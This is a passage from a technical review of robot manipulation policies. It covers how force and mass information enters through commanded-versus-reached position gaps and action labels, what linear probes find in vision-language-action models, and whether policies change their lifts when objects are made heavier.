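Xu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether a policy can learn to use the gap. Their robot had to pick boxes off a moving conveyor belt and sort them by weight. The boxes looked identical but weighed either 50 or 350 grams. The extra 300 grams adds about 2.9 newtons of load, which would widen the gap by 1.7 to 9 millimetres at the vertical stiffnesses the team measured.

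The operator steered one arm, the leader, and the robot's arm followed it. This gave the team two sets of positions, the leader's commands and the positions the follower reached, from which they trained three versions of the policy:

- **Reached positions only.** The policy receives reached positions and learns to output them.
- **Commands as output.** The policy receives reached positions and learns to output the operator's commands.
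- **Commands as input and output.** The policy receives both and learns to output commands.

With Diffusion Policy, a common imitation-learning network, the version that took commands as input correctly sorted 41 of the 46 boxes it placed. The other two versions correctly sorted 17 of 33 and 20 of 36, which is about chance. With π0, the version that took commands as input scored 48 of 49, compared with 16 of 32 and 28 of 45 for the others, but it also handled computing delays differently.

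All three versions received images, so the camera does not explain the difference. The operators knew each box's weight in advance, but the policy was not given it, so it could match their choices only by using some sign of the weight in its inputs. This is good evidence that the inputs contained information about weight and that the policy used it, since the boxes were identical and offered no obvious visual cues. It doesn't show that the policy estimates mass in grams, because a single threshold on the gap could separate two weights. Training on this task also encouraged the policy to tell the weights apart, which ordinary pick-and-place training often does not do.

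Receiving the commands also helped with contact. When the plug hid the socket from the camera, the π0 version with both inputs inserted it in 16 of 20 trials, while the version that only output commands succeeded in 8 of 20. Legged robots can use the same kind of signal. In *Blind Dexterity* (2026), a humanoid walked without an inertial sensor because its commanded and measured joint positions and velocities carried enough information about the forces on its body.

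### Force in the training labels

The gap between the commanded and reached positions can affect a policy that never receives it as an input. When an operator presses on a table, the leader arm's position corresponds to a point below the surface, while the follower stops at the surface. The policy can be trained to copy either position. If it copies the follower's, it sends the hand to the surface, where the gap and the force are both zero. If it copies the leader's, it commands a point 5 millimetres lower, and the hand presses on the table with 4 newtons.

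In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe ALOHA, a system in which the leader's joint positions serve as commands to the follower. They record the leader's positions as actions because the difference between the leader's and follower's positions implicitly defines the force.

Not every training pipeline uses recorded commands as action labels. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond State-as-Action* that the released pipeline for BridgeData V2, a large set of robot demonstrations, computes arm actions from measured motion. DROID, another large dataset, stores commands separately. Two policies described as trained on "robot actions" may therefore differ in whether their labels included information about force.

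Several groups have compared commands with reached positions as training labels. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 separately on each, using the same recordings. Wong, Liu and Dayoub (2026), in *Beyond Implicit Force*, made the same comparison with ACT, the network that Zhao and colleagues introduced with ALOHA.

In *DexForce* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a person moved the robot's fingers by hand, so there were no commands to record. Instead, the team measured the contact force f with sensors at the base of the fingertips and shifted each observed position x_o to a new target, x_f = x_o + k_f f. Their controller had a stiffness of 310 newtons per metre, so the spring law gives an offset of 3.2 millimetres per newton. The team used 4.5 millimetres per newton, which they tuned by hand until the robot could repeat the demonstrations. The robot then replayed each demonstration so that the camera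 could record it without a human hand in view.

The table compares success rates with each kind of label. For Xu, Zheng and colleagues, it gives the π0 results without commands as input.

| Study | Task | Reached positions as labels | Commands or force-shifted targets as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Zheng and colleagues | Press a stiff microwave button | 0% | 90% |
| Xu, Zheng and colleagues | Insert a plug, socket visible | 0% | 95% |
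| Xu, Zheng and colleagues | Grasp an object for the microwave | 95% | 90% |
| Li and colleagues | Insert a cable fully | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Join two connectors | 0% | 33.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Move a soft package to a tray | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Wong and colleagues | Wipe a board | 15% | 60% |
| Wong and colleagues | Insert a plug within two attempts | 0% | 30% |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues | Average of six finger tasks | Near 0% | 76% |

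Each rate comes from only 10 to 35 trials per task, but the choice of label consistently matters most when the robot has to keep pushing after something has stopped it. In cable insertion, both versions aligned the plug in 77.1% of trials and differed only in the final push. Full insertion rose to 71.4% when Li and colleagues used commands as labels only when they stayed far from the reached positions, and used reached positions otherwise. This supports the view that the commands help mainly at those moments.

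The same problem can affect the grip. When a gripper holds a rigid plug, its measured opening equals the plug's width. A policy that copies this opening barely squeezes the plug, and Xu, Zheng and colleagues saw it slip.

### Copying a force without sensing it

How well a policy can perform by copying forces, without any force input, depends on the task. Chen, Yu and colleagues trained some policies with only images as input, without joint positions or force readings, and used the force-shifted targets as labels. For sliding a cube along a surface, the reported rates imply that the image-only policy succeeded in 17 of 30 trials, against 27 with force readings as input. For opening an AirPods case, the corresponding figures are 1 and 17, and the image-only policy often pushed too hard and in the wrong direction.

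An experiment by Wong and colleagues distinguishes more clearly between copying commands and sensing force. Their robot pressed a collapsible bottle that was either vented and soft or locked and stiff, and the bottle looked much the same in both states. The robot was supposed to squash the soft bottle and back away from the stiff one. Trained on the operator's commands, the policy succeeded in all 10 trials with the soft bottle and none of the 10 with the stiff one. With torque estimates from motor current as an added input, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with the soft bottle and 8 of 10 with the stiff one.

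The bottle results suggest that the ordinary ACT policy reproduces the operator's push but does not adjust it to the resistance it meets. This is narrower than the implicit force-awareness that Wong and colleagues attribute to the policy. By the three tests for a learned quantity, pressing with a suitable force is therefore not enough to show that the policy has information about force.

Force inputs can sometimes make up for labels that lack force. In Wong and colleagues' wiping task, adding torque as an input raised the policy trained on reached positions from 15% to 95%. The policy may have learned that low torque usually came before further downward movement, and so kept moving down until the torque rose. Yet the DexForce policies trained on reached positions failed even though they received force readings. Stiffness might explain the difference, though neither study tested this. The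 soft DexForce fingers need a target more than 3 millimetres past a surface for each newton they apply.

### Equal success at different grip forces

In *GIFT*, Sarusi (2026) tested what each input adds when the demonstrations stay the same. In 73 recording sessions, a person grasped and held a plastic cup while wearing a glove that measured finger bend and fingertip force. Sarusi then trained three policies with the same network, settings and random seed, and ran them on a robot hand without touch sensors. During use, the robot estimated fingertip force from the motor current beyond what it needed to move the empty hand.

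| Inputs | Cups grasped and held | Median grip force |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0 of 15 | No grasp |
| Images and hand state | 25 of 25 | 2.55 N |
| Images, hand state and fingertip force | 25 of 25 | 1.20 N |

The force input did not improve the success rate, but without it the robot squeezed more than twice as hard, with 2.55 newtons instead of 1.20. Success meant holding the cup without crushing or dropping it, which a wide range of forces can do. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, two fingers pressing with 1.20 newtons each can hold about 120 grams, far more than an empty plastic cup is likely to weigh. The 2.55-newton grip was still too gentle to crush the cup, but it could break a more fragile object that the 1.20-newton grip would leave intact.

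Park and colleagues address this problem by using an object's material and shape to calculate whether the recorded forces would damage it. The public models they tested had much lower success rates when predicted damage counted as failure. This is one example of a wider problem with using success rates as evidence of what a policy has learned.

Sarusi attributes the hand-state policy's successful grasps to information about timing. The hand state showed how far the grasp had progressed, which the images barely revealed. It contained no force information, because it recorded the finger positions the policy had last commanded, not the positions the fingers had reached, so the policy could not infer force from the difference between the two. A lack of force information therefore does not explain why the image-only policy failed where the hand-state policy succeeded.

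The experiment used one cup in one place, with a fixed arm path, and the operator who judged success knew which policy was running. The force values are approximate, though they came from the same estimator for both policies. The image-only trials took place in a separate session, where policies with hand state succeeded in all three control trials. The difference in grip force is still convincing for this cup, but the experiment provides little evidence of how large it would be for others.

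The policy with hand state would count as vision-only under the definition Yang and colleagues use. A reader who saw only that label and the 25 successes could easily conclude that images alone were enough.

### Removing or freezing the joint readings

Researchers testing what a policy has learned from vision should therefore list every input, including joint positions, past commands and motor currents, and say how many past time steps the policy receives. They should also state whether the action labels are commands or reached positions, and how the controller turns them into force. They should then test the policy with the joint readings removed or frozen.

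Retraining a policy without joint readings shows whether it can do the task without them, but not whether the original policy used them to infer force. Removing the readings can even improve performance. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), policies without joint readings succeeded in 85% of trials at new heights and 64% at new horizontal positions, compared with 0% and 6% for policies with them. The paper attributes the difference to policies overfitting to the training paths when they receive joint readings. Its image-only policies had two wide-angle wrist cameras and output movements relative to the hand's current position, so the result may not apply to other set-ups.

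Freezing holds a trained policy's joint readings constant during a test, without retraining it. If the policy's behaviour changes, it depends on those readings. The change doesn't show whether the policy uses them to infer force, because freezing removes information about position and timing as well. The frozen readings also contradict the moving images, and this mismatch, which never occurred in training, could make the policy fail on its own.

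For a policy that receives both commanded and reached positions, a more selective test would remove only the gap between them. While the hand presses on the table, the experimenter replaces the reached position in the policy's input with the commanded one. This changes the reading by only 5 millimetres but removes the evidence of a 4-newton force. The reverse test adds a false 5-millimetre gap while the hand moves through empty air. A policy that treats the gap as a sign of contact should respond as if the hand had touched something.

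Changing the controller's stiffness can test whether a policy senses force or only reads or copies positions. If the experimenter halves the stiffness to 400 newtons per metre, the same command presses on the table with 2 newtons instead of 4, but the gap between the commanded and actual positions is still 5 millimetres. A policy that copies commands will press too lightly, and one that reads the gap will have little sign of the error apart from a larger lag in free movement. To correct the force, the policy would need motor current readings, a touch sensor or a visible effect of the force, such as ink left on a whiteboard.

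## What do probes find inside vision-based policies?

Probes detect contact fairly easily in vision-based policies, but recover very little about how hard the contact is. They also find some information about mass and fragility, but no more than you could guess from roughly knowing what kind of object it is. These results apply only to the first of the three tests, which is whether the policy has the information.

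### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a policy's activations carry information about mass. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained policy on recordings of many objects and save the activations of one layer. A layer produces one vector for each image patch and each piece of the instruction, so the researcher averages a group of them into a single vector x per object.
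2. Fit a linear model that predicts each object's label from x, using only some of the objects.
3. Test the linear model on the remaining objects.
4. Compare its score with a baseline, such as guessing.

The policy's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. The probe is deliberately small because a large network could work out the answer from raw image features by itself, and its success would be weak evidence of what the policy had learned.

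For a property with K classes, such as material, the probe computes one score per class and picks the highest: ŷ = argmax_c (Wx + b)_c. Fitting finds the weights W and offsets b that minimise −Σ log softmax(Wx + b)_y + γ‖W‖². The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, y is the correct class, and the sum runs over the training objects. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training objects. Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 1/K.

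A ranking probe tests for a property that comes in degrees, such as mass, by comparing two objects. It computes h = wᵀ(x_i − x_j) + b, where x_i and x_j are the policy's activations for the two objects, and predicts that object i is heavier if h is positive. Guessing would be right half the time. The predicted probability that object i is heavier is σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), and fitting maximises the probability of the correct answers, with a similar penalty on w. Suppose the activations have only two components, with (3, 1) for a mug and (1, 2) for a sponge, and the fitted probe has w = (2, −1) and b = 0. The difference is (2, −1), so h = 5 and the predicted probability that the mug is heavier is 99%.

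### Mass and fragility in seven policies

Xu used both kinds of probe on seven VLAs, including π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA, an open-source model. The objects came from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot recordings (200 objects), and DROID (88). The policies received a frame from 30% of the way through each recording and the instruction to pick up the named object, but no joint readings. The probes covered twelve properties, of which five were physical: mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The others included category, material, price and whether the object typically makes a sound.

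The labels came from GPT-4.1, a language model that received only the objects' names. For mass, it picked the heavier object in every pair, with each pair presented in both orders, and a statistical model turned these choices into a score for each object. When checked against measured weights, about 84% of the choices were right. Xu had no human data to check the friction labels against.

On average over the seven policies, probes could decode all twelve properties better than chance from the object's name in the instruction, from each camera, and from the part of the network that produces actions. The name was the best source for ten of the twelve.

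| Property, read from the object's name | Probe | Percentage points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Classes | 41 |
| Material | Classes | 37 |
| Sound | Ranking | 31 |
| Price | Ranking | 30 |
| Mass | Ranking | 19 |
| Fragility | Ranking | 19 |

Chance is 50% for a ranking probe, so the mass probe picked the heavier of two unfamiliar objects about 69% of the time.

Comparing gains over chance exaggerates the gap between mass and category, because a ranking probe can beat chance by at most 50 percentage points, while a probe for ten classes can beat it by 90. If there were ten categories, the category probe would have made 46% of the possible gain and the mass probe 38%. Sound and price are fairer comparisons for mass, because they were also tested with ranking probes, which were right about 80% of the time. The name therefore still contains less information about mass than about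 price.

### Mass or kind of object

The labels depend only on object names, so a carton of milk has the same mass label whether it is full or empty. The probe can therefore only find what is typical of objects with a given name. Testing on unfamiliar objects stops it from succeeding by memorising each object's label, but it can still rely on the kind of object.

Roughly identifying the kind of object would be enough to produce Xu's result. The larger test had 40 objects, which form 780 pairs. Suppose 20 were fruits and 20 were tools, and every tool was heavier than every fruit. A probe that could only distinguish fruits from tools would get all 400 mixed pairs right and half of the other 380 by guessing, for a score of 76%, compared with the mass probe's 69%.

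The choice of frame also limits the result. An image from 30% of the way through a recording may come before the lift, so it may not show the slipping or sagging that can reveal weight to a camera. These probes test what a policy's activations carry about an object from its name and appearance, not whether the activations reflect its weight as the robot lifts it.

The tests were also smaller than the number of pairs suggests. The DROID test had 105 pairs but only 15 objects, so a single misjudged object could affect 14 pairs, or 13% of the test. A probe that ranked objects at random would typically score about 10 percentage points away from 50% with 15 objects, and 5.5 points away with 40. The average of the two tests would typically differ from 50% by about 5.5 points too. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a result 19 points above 50%, but it could easily explain a difference of a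 few points between two properties.

### Three standard controls

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for memorisation in probes of language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels. A probe can only do this by memorising, so they judged probes by selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A version for robots would give each object a random "mass". The probe should then average 50% accuracy on unfamiliar objects, and repeating the test with many random labellings would measure how much the score varies by chance.

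The next control is to probe a network with the same structure but random weights. Random layers still preserve much of the information in an image. If the blue cups are always the heavy ones, a probe could read "heavy" from an untrained network, because the random layers would preserve the colour. A probe score is evidence that training added something only if it is higher than the score from the untrained network.

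Researchers can also check whether a probe is only inferring mass from the object's identity. One way is to delete the directions in the activations that predict the object's category, then fit the mass probe again. A cleaner way is to keep the object the same and change its mass, for example by filling one carton to several levels. If the carton is closed, the probe has to use images from the lift, because earlier images cannot show how full it is.

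Xu tested on unfamiliar objects but did not use random labels or untrained networks. The study did compare each policy with the vision-language model it was built from, which shows how much of the information was there before robot training.

### Distances between activations

A probe finds a property even if the property affects the activations only faintly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience with no parameters to fit, tests whether the property shapes the activations enough that objects with similar values have similar activations.

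The researcher measures two distances between each pair of objects. The distance between their activations is 1 − (x_i · x_j)/(‖x_i‖‖x_j‖), which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. The distance in the property is |s_i − s_j| for scores, or for classes, 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if the pairs come in the same order on both lists and near 0 if the lists are unrelated.

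Suppose mass shifts the activations by 1 unit in one direction, while category shifts them by 10 units in other directions. A probe could still read mass perfectly, but the distances between activations would mostly reflect category, so the RSA score for mass would be close to zero.

In the activations for the object's name, Xu found the highest scores for where the object is usually kept (0.29) and its material (0.28). No physical property scored above 0.21. In the activations for the camera images, price scored highest (0.28 for the outside camera and 0.31 for the wrist camera), followed by deformability (0.18 and 0.26). Fragility scored zero or less there, although a probe could read it.

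A robot doesn't need to know an object's price to pick it up, so the high score for price probably means that the distances reflect the kind of object, and objects of the same kind tend to cost similar amounts. The low scores for physical properties don't show that a policy lacks the information or cannot use it, because a later layer can detect a faint direction just as a probe does.

### Before and after robot training

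Xu found that 11 of the 12 physical properties were harder to decode from the activations for the object's name after robot training than before. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for fragility, 8 for mass and 7 for deformability, which were three of the four largest drops. If handling objects taught a policy about their physics, these properties should have become easier to decode.

In the activations for the outside camera, accuracy rose by 2 points on average, with the largest gain for mass (8 points) and a gain of 3 for fragility. Robot training therefore seems to have weakened what the policies carried over from text about mass and strengthened what they drew from images. The policies may have learned visible signs of weight, or they may have adapted to robot footage in general. Neither the loss nor the gain is much larger than the chance variation for this many objects, though comparing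 two networks on the same objects cancels some of that variation. Averaging over seven policies does not remove the rest, because they were all tested on the same objects.

The RSA scores hardly changed. The rank correlation between the order of the twelve properties before and after robot training was 0.91 for the name and 0.97 for the images. Xu also examined five policies after further training on the simulated LIBERO tasks. Probes were too noisy with only 13 objects, so Xu compared the policies using RSA alone. For the two cameras, the scores of physical properties fell by 0.04 and 0.03 on average, while those of the other properties rose by 0.03.

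### Positions and other visible states

Linear probes do much better with quantities that are visible in the image. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) probed OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, for the positions of two mugs in a simulated task. On new episodes, the probe explained 58% to 97% of the variation in position, depending on the mug and the direction. A probe that also received a candidate sequence of actions explained 90% to 98% of the variation in how far those actions would move the mugs.

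According to Xu, earlier studies used linear probes to read symbolic states of objects and actions, signs of whether an attempt would succeed, the angle of the hand, and the opening of the gripper. None of these is a force or a mass, but these studies show that linear probes can work well on such policies. A poor result for force is therefore unlikely to mean that the method fails in general.

### Contact force in policies trained without it

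In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) probed three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1.7) for measured contact force. They also probed DreamZero, a world-action model, and several image and video networks. None of these models had received force as an input or learned to predict it.

The recordings came from two datasets. In Hoi!, people open drawers, doors and cabinets with a hand-held gripper that measures force. For this dataset, the team tested the probes on recordings from rooms it had not used to fit them. In RH20T, people control robots through more than 140 tasks, and a sensor at the robot's wrist measures force. RH20T supplied 11,768 test clips of 8.5 seconds each. Hoi! supplied 151 test clips, or 260 including those the team used to choose layers.

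The probe scores each image patch and outputs the highest score, û = max_k (wᵀz_k + b), where z_k is the activation vector of patch k. This lets it respond to the small part of the image where contact happens without anyone labeling that location.

Tristram and colleagues scored three abilities separately:

- **Detecting contact.** This score is the probability that a random moment with at least 2 newtons of force gets a higher prediction than a random moment with less. Guessing gives 0.5.
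- **Tracking force.** This is the correlation between predicted and measured force within a single episode of contact, averaged over episodes. Guessing gives 0.
- **Estimating its size.** This is R², the share of the variation in contact force that the predictions explain. It is negative if they are worse than always predicting the mean.

The table shows the first two scores, both obtained with the camera on the gripper. The networks are DINOv3, for single images, and V-JEPA 2.1, for video.

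| Network | Contact, Hoi! | Tracking, Hoi! | Contact, RH20T | Tracking, RH20T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.80 | 0.15 | Not tested | Not tested |
| π0 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| DreamZero | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| DINOv3 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Task and timing, no video | Not tested | Not tested | 0.68 | 0.02 |

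The policies' activations clearly separate contact from no contact. But DINOv3's activations separate them at least as well, even though it processes one image at a time and has had no robot training. A gripper closed around a handle is usually pulling on it, so a probe could detect most contacts from the arrangement of the scene. In recordings where the gripper surrounds a handle without touching it, that arrangement would no longer indicate contact.

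The last row is a control that predicts force from the name of the task, in some versions together with the time since the start, without using images. Tristram and colleagues conclude that the networks' scores do not come from recognising the task. That is convincing for the better video networks' tracking scores but less so for contact. The control scores 0.18 above chance on contact and π0 scores 0.24, so a predictor without images can achieve most of π0's margin. On tracking, GR00T's 0.03 is barely above the control's 0.02.

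Tracking is the more demanding test because it compares moments within one episode. The object, room and task stay the same, so a probe gains nothing by recognising them. The three VLAs had the lowest tracking scores of all the networks on Hoi!. π0 and GR00T also had the lowest scores on RH20T, where the team did not test OpenVLA. Part of the VLAs' scores on Hoi! came from the start and end of contact. When only moments above 2 newtons were counted, π0's score fell from 0.23 to 0.10 and GR00T's from 0.30 to 0.16. DreamZero still scored 0.33, the highest of any network.

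None of the three VLAs gave a useful estimate of the size of the force. On Hoi!, R² was negative for all of them. Even after the team rescaled the VLAs' predictions to fit the test answers as closely as possible, the predictions explained no more than 5% of the variation on either dataset, so poor calibration was not the main reason for the failure. V-JEPA 2.1 did best without rescaling, explaining 17% of the variation on Hoi! and 13% on RH20T.

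Robot training made little difference here as well. GR00T and the vision-language model it builds on had similar tracking scores, and so did two other pairs of networks. DreamZero scored higher than its base model on Hoi! (0.46 against 0.35) but lower on RH20T (0.15 against 0.18). The two models process video differently, so the gain on Hoi! may not come from robot training.

Tristram and colleagues suggest two reasons for the VLAs' weak results. A model can copy a demonstrated motion without representing the force behind it, and the image-processing parts of these models were trained to match pictures with text, which rewards recognising objects more than noticing subtle signs of contact. The layer-by-layer results fit the second reason. On Hoi!, tracking scores were only 0.10 to 0.18 at the output of the image-processing parts. They rose somewhat in the first half of the language model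 and generally fell in the second, reaching −0.09 in π0's last layer. The part of π0 that generates actions can still use the information lost by the last layer, because it draws on every layer.

### What a weak probe result leaves open

A linear probe can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. Tristram and colleagues tried a readout with about 4.3 million parameters on the image and video networks, using footage from the camera worn by the person. The readout raised V-JEPA 2.1's tracking score from 0.37 to 0.44 but lowered the scores of two other networks. They did not try it on the policies.

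Training V-JEPA 2.1 further on RH20T's force measurements raised its tracking score on that dataset from 0.19 to 0.33 and the share of variation explained from 10% to 23%. The video therefore contained more information about force than a linear probe could recover from the original activations. The policies' low scores may likewise reflect information their training discarded as well as information the camera did not capture.

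The policies also processed recordings instead of controlling a robot, and in the Hoi! recordings a person held the gripper. The team probed the activations for images and, in OpenVLA, also those for actions. GR00T received no joint readings, and the team did not probe the part of π0 that generates actions. If a policy infers force from the gap between commanded and reached positions, this experiment would not show it.

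### A policy that trained with touch

Training with touch makes more information about contact available from the camera. *CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learns from a wrist camera and two touch-sensing pads on the gripper. During training, the same small output network predicted from each sense separately whether the pads were touching the grasped object and how strongly. Its predictions were trained on labels computed from the touch sensors, and those from vision were also trained to match those from touch.

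On new recordings, contact predictions were right 92.65% of the time using the wrist camera and 99.91% of the time using touch. Always giving the same answer was right 81.37% of the time, so the camera achieved about 61% of the possible improvement over that baseline, or (92.65 − 81.37)/(100 − 81.37).

These predictions are about contact between the gripper's pads and the object it holds. A closed gripper with an eraser between its fingers is easy to recognise. The predictions do not cover contact between the eraser and the whiteboard, which is often harder to see.

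Predictions of strength from the wrist camera, on a four-level scale from none to high, were also 79.23% accurate, against 93.33% for touch. But the wrong predictions were often very confident. Cross-entropy, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.21 for the camera, only slightly better than the 1.39 (ln 4) from giving each level a probability of 25%. A controller that relied on the confidence of these predictions could therefore make bad decisions about force.

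Jin and colleagues then froze the system and fitted linear probes to predict a coarse map of the force across both pads. They compared the results with two controls. The first always predicts the average map for the task. The second pairs each map with activations from another moment of the same task, which keeps information about the task but removes the link between each map and its moment.

| Source of the prediction | Average error, relative units |
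|---|---|
| Touch | 0.16 |
| Touch and wrist camera combined | 0.18 |
| Wrist camera | 0.37 |
| Average map for the task | 0.49 |
| Combined activations from another moment | 0.58 |

The wrist camera reduced the error by about 23% compared with the task average, while touch reduced it by 68%. So even in a system trained with touch, the camera activations contained much more information about whether there was contact than about how the force was spread. The results do not show what a policy trained only on images would learn, because touch supplied both the labels and part of the training signal.

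### Mass in a network that receives force

Mass is much easier to decode from a network whose input depends directly on it. Takahashi, Murakami and colleagues trained a network on simulated force and torque readings from two fingertips, with no images, in *Language-Grounded Force/Torque Pretraining for Extrinsic Contact Perception* (2026). It classified unfamiliar objects as light or heavy from 0.8 seconds of readings, with an F1 score of 93% to 94% averaged over the two classes. Guessing would give about 50%.

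The simulation varied the objects' density, so size did not determine mass, and the labels came from the simulated mass rather than the object's name. The network therefore could not rely on recognising a carton of milk and predicting the usual weight of a carton.

That network was trained on descriptions that included the words "light" and "heavy". Takahashi and colleagues also trained a network without descriptions, only to fill in missing parts of the force signal, and a linear probe classified weight from it with a score of 87%. A network can therefore encode information about mass without being trained to do so, at least when the input depends on mass and the training task rewards tracking the load.

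## Do policies act on the physical properties that probes find?

Policies mostly do not act on mass. Xu made simulated containers 8 to 25 times heavier and signalled the change in words or pictures. Most policies lifted them as before, and the few that changed their lift did not adjust it to the mass. Other researchers have edited policies' activations to control speed, height and choice of grasp, but not force or mass.

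### Why a policy can ignore what it encodes

A network's output may depend on only some of the directions in its activations. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, h₁ for the distance to a cup and h₂ for the cup's mass, and the next step computes the hand's speed as 0.5h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can read the mass perfectly from h₂, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the speed. A real policy has many later layers instead of these two weights, and a probe's score does not show which directions those layers use.

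A VLA starts from a network that already distinguishes many kinds of object, and training has little reason to remove information that goes unused.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five VLAs with correct, blank and altered instructions. A linear probe on each policy's late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. On tasks that the scene made obvious, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of runs with a blank instruction, against 100% with the correct one. On tasks where the scene left the goal unclear, a blank instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. A finding that a policy doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the situations tested.

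There are two ways to test whether a policy uses a physical property. An experimenter can change the property itself, for example by filling a carton, and watch the policy's actions. This shows whether the property affects the actions, but not which activations are responsible. The experimenter can also change the activations and watch the actions. This tests whether the policy uses a particular piece of internal information, though the edit may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

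When the world changes, small differences in a robot's movement soon alter what its camera sees, which alters its next movement. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids this feedback when testing instructions by recording a policy's inputs during a successful run, then generating actions again from the same inputs with a different instruction. Any consistent difference in the actions then comes from the change in instruction.

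How a policy's actions should change with an object's mass depends on what the policy outputs. *IMPACT* (2026) explains that a policy commanding positions must learn to aim above its target when lifting something heavy, because gravity pulls the hand below the commanded position. If an arm has a vertical stiffness of 800 newtons per metre and does not compensate for the load, an extra 277 grams lowers the hand by 3.4 millimetres. A policy that uses mass could aim that much higher, grip harder or lift more slowly.

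### Making the milk carton heavier

Xu tested six VLAs in LIBERO, where objects have a uniform density of 100 kilograms per cubic metre, a tenth that of water, so containers weigh about as much as real empty ones. Xu added the mass of realistic contents to each container without changing its shape or starting position.

In 13 tasks the container was opaque and closed, so only the instruction could signal the change. The milk carton had four set-ups:

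| Set-up | Name in the instruction | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the milk | 31.7 g |
| Rephrased | the carton of milk | 31.7 g |
| Empty | the empty carton of milk | 31.7 g |
| Full | the full carton of milk | 308.9 g |

The rephrased and empty set-ups are controls. "The full carton of milk" implies more weight than the original wording, but it is also a longer phrase that was not in the policy's training data. If a policy also changes its lift for "the carton of milk", the new wording is enough to explain the change. The empty set-up adds an adjective that implies a light load, so a policy that uses the meaning of the words should respond differently to "empty" and "full".

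In the other 10 tasks, the container was an open mug or bowl. Xu kept the instruction the same, rendered coffee or soup inside, and added the liquid's mass.

Each policy ran every task 20 times in each set-up. All six succeeded less often with full containers. When the change was signalled in words, the success rate fell from 71% to 12% for SmolVLA, a small open-source policy, and from 81% to 49% for OpenVLA. Most of this loss came from the wording, since going from "empty" to "full", which also added the mass, lowered no policy's success rate by more than 8 percentage points. When the contents were visible, the rate fell from 93% to 74% for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates actions as a sequence of symbols, and from 90% to 77% for π0.5.

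VLA-JEPA, which also learns to predict a compressed version of future scenes, lost less than 10 points with either cue. It could have adjusted its lift to the load, or made its usual lift with a grip that was already strong enough.

### Comparing the lifts

To distinguish these possibilities, Xu compared the ten actions that each policy commanded starting when the gripper began to close. People lift heavier objects later and more slowly, so if a policy uses mass, these actions should differ between light and heavy objects.

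The distance between two runs e and e′ is the root-mean-square difference between their actions:

d(e, e′) = √[(1/TD) Σₜ ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖²]

T is the number of steps, here 10, and D is the number of components in each action. Xu calculated the measure for all seven components and for vertical movement alone. Because the measure takes size into account, it can distinguish a fast lift from a slow one, which a measure of direction could not.

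Runs of the same task differ even when nothing about the object changes, so Xu divided by that variation:

R = d̄(original, changed) / ½[d̄(original, original) + d̄(changed, changed)]

Each d̄ is an average over pairs of runs. Suppose two ordinary runs differ by 10 millimetres per step on average, and so do two full-carton runs. If an ordinary run and a full-carton run also differ by 10 millimetres, R is 1, and the full carton has had no detectable effect. If they differ by 14 millimetres, R is 1.4.

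The table gives R for vertical movement, averaged over tasks.

| Set-up | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | SmolVLA | VLA-JEPA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased, normal mass | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| "Empty", normal mass | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| "Full", added mass | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.38 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Visible contents, added mass | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

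Most of the ratios are close to 1. The exception is SmolVLA when words signal the change. With the "full" instruction, it lifted 9.2 millimetres per step more slowly, and it was slower in 11 of 13 tasks. But it also slowed by 9.3 millimetres per step for "empty" and by 6.9 for the neutral rephrasing. Without these controls, the slowdown for "full" would look like human caution with a heavy object.

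When the contents were visible, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA changed their lifts in the wrong direction. They lifted the full containers faster in all 10 tasks, by 7.3 and 2.7 millimetres per step respectively.

Xu attributes the faster lifts to the changed appearance. This is plausible, since neither policy changed its lift much when only words signalled the added mass. But the visible-contents tasks had no equivalent of the "empty" control. A mug that looks full of coffee but keeps its original mass would separate the effect of appearance from that of weight. A heavier mug also holds the hand back, and a policy may respond to the hand being too low by commanding a larger upward step. Xu excluded such reactions for π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, which plan 50 steps at a time, by keeping only runs where the ten actions came from a plan made before the lift. Xu did not apply this filter to the other three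 policies.

For the three filtered policies, the experiment therefore tests only whether they anticipate weight from a cue, not whether they would respond once the object slipped or the arm lagged.

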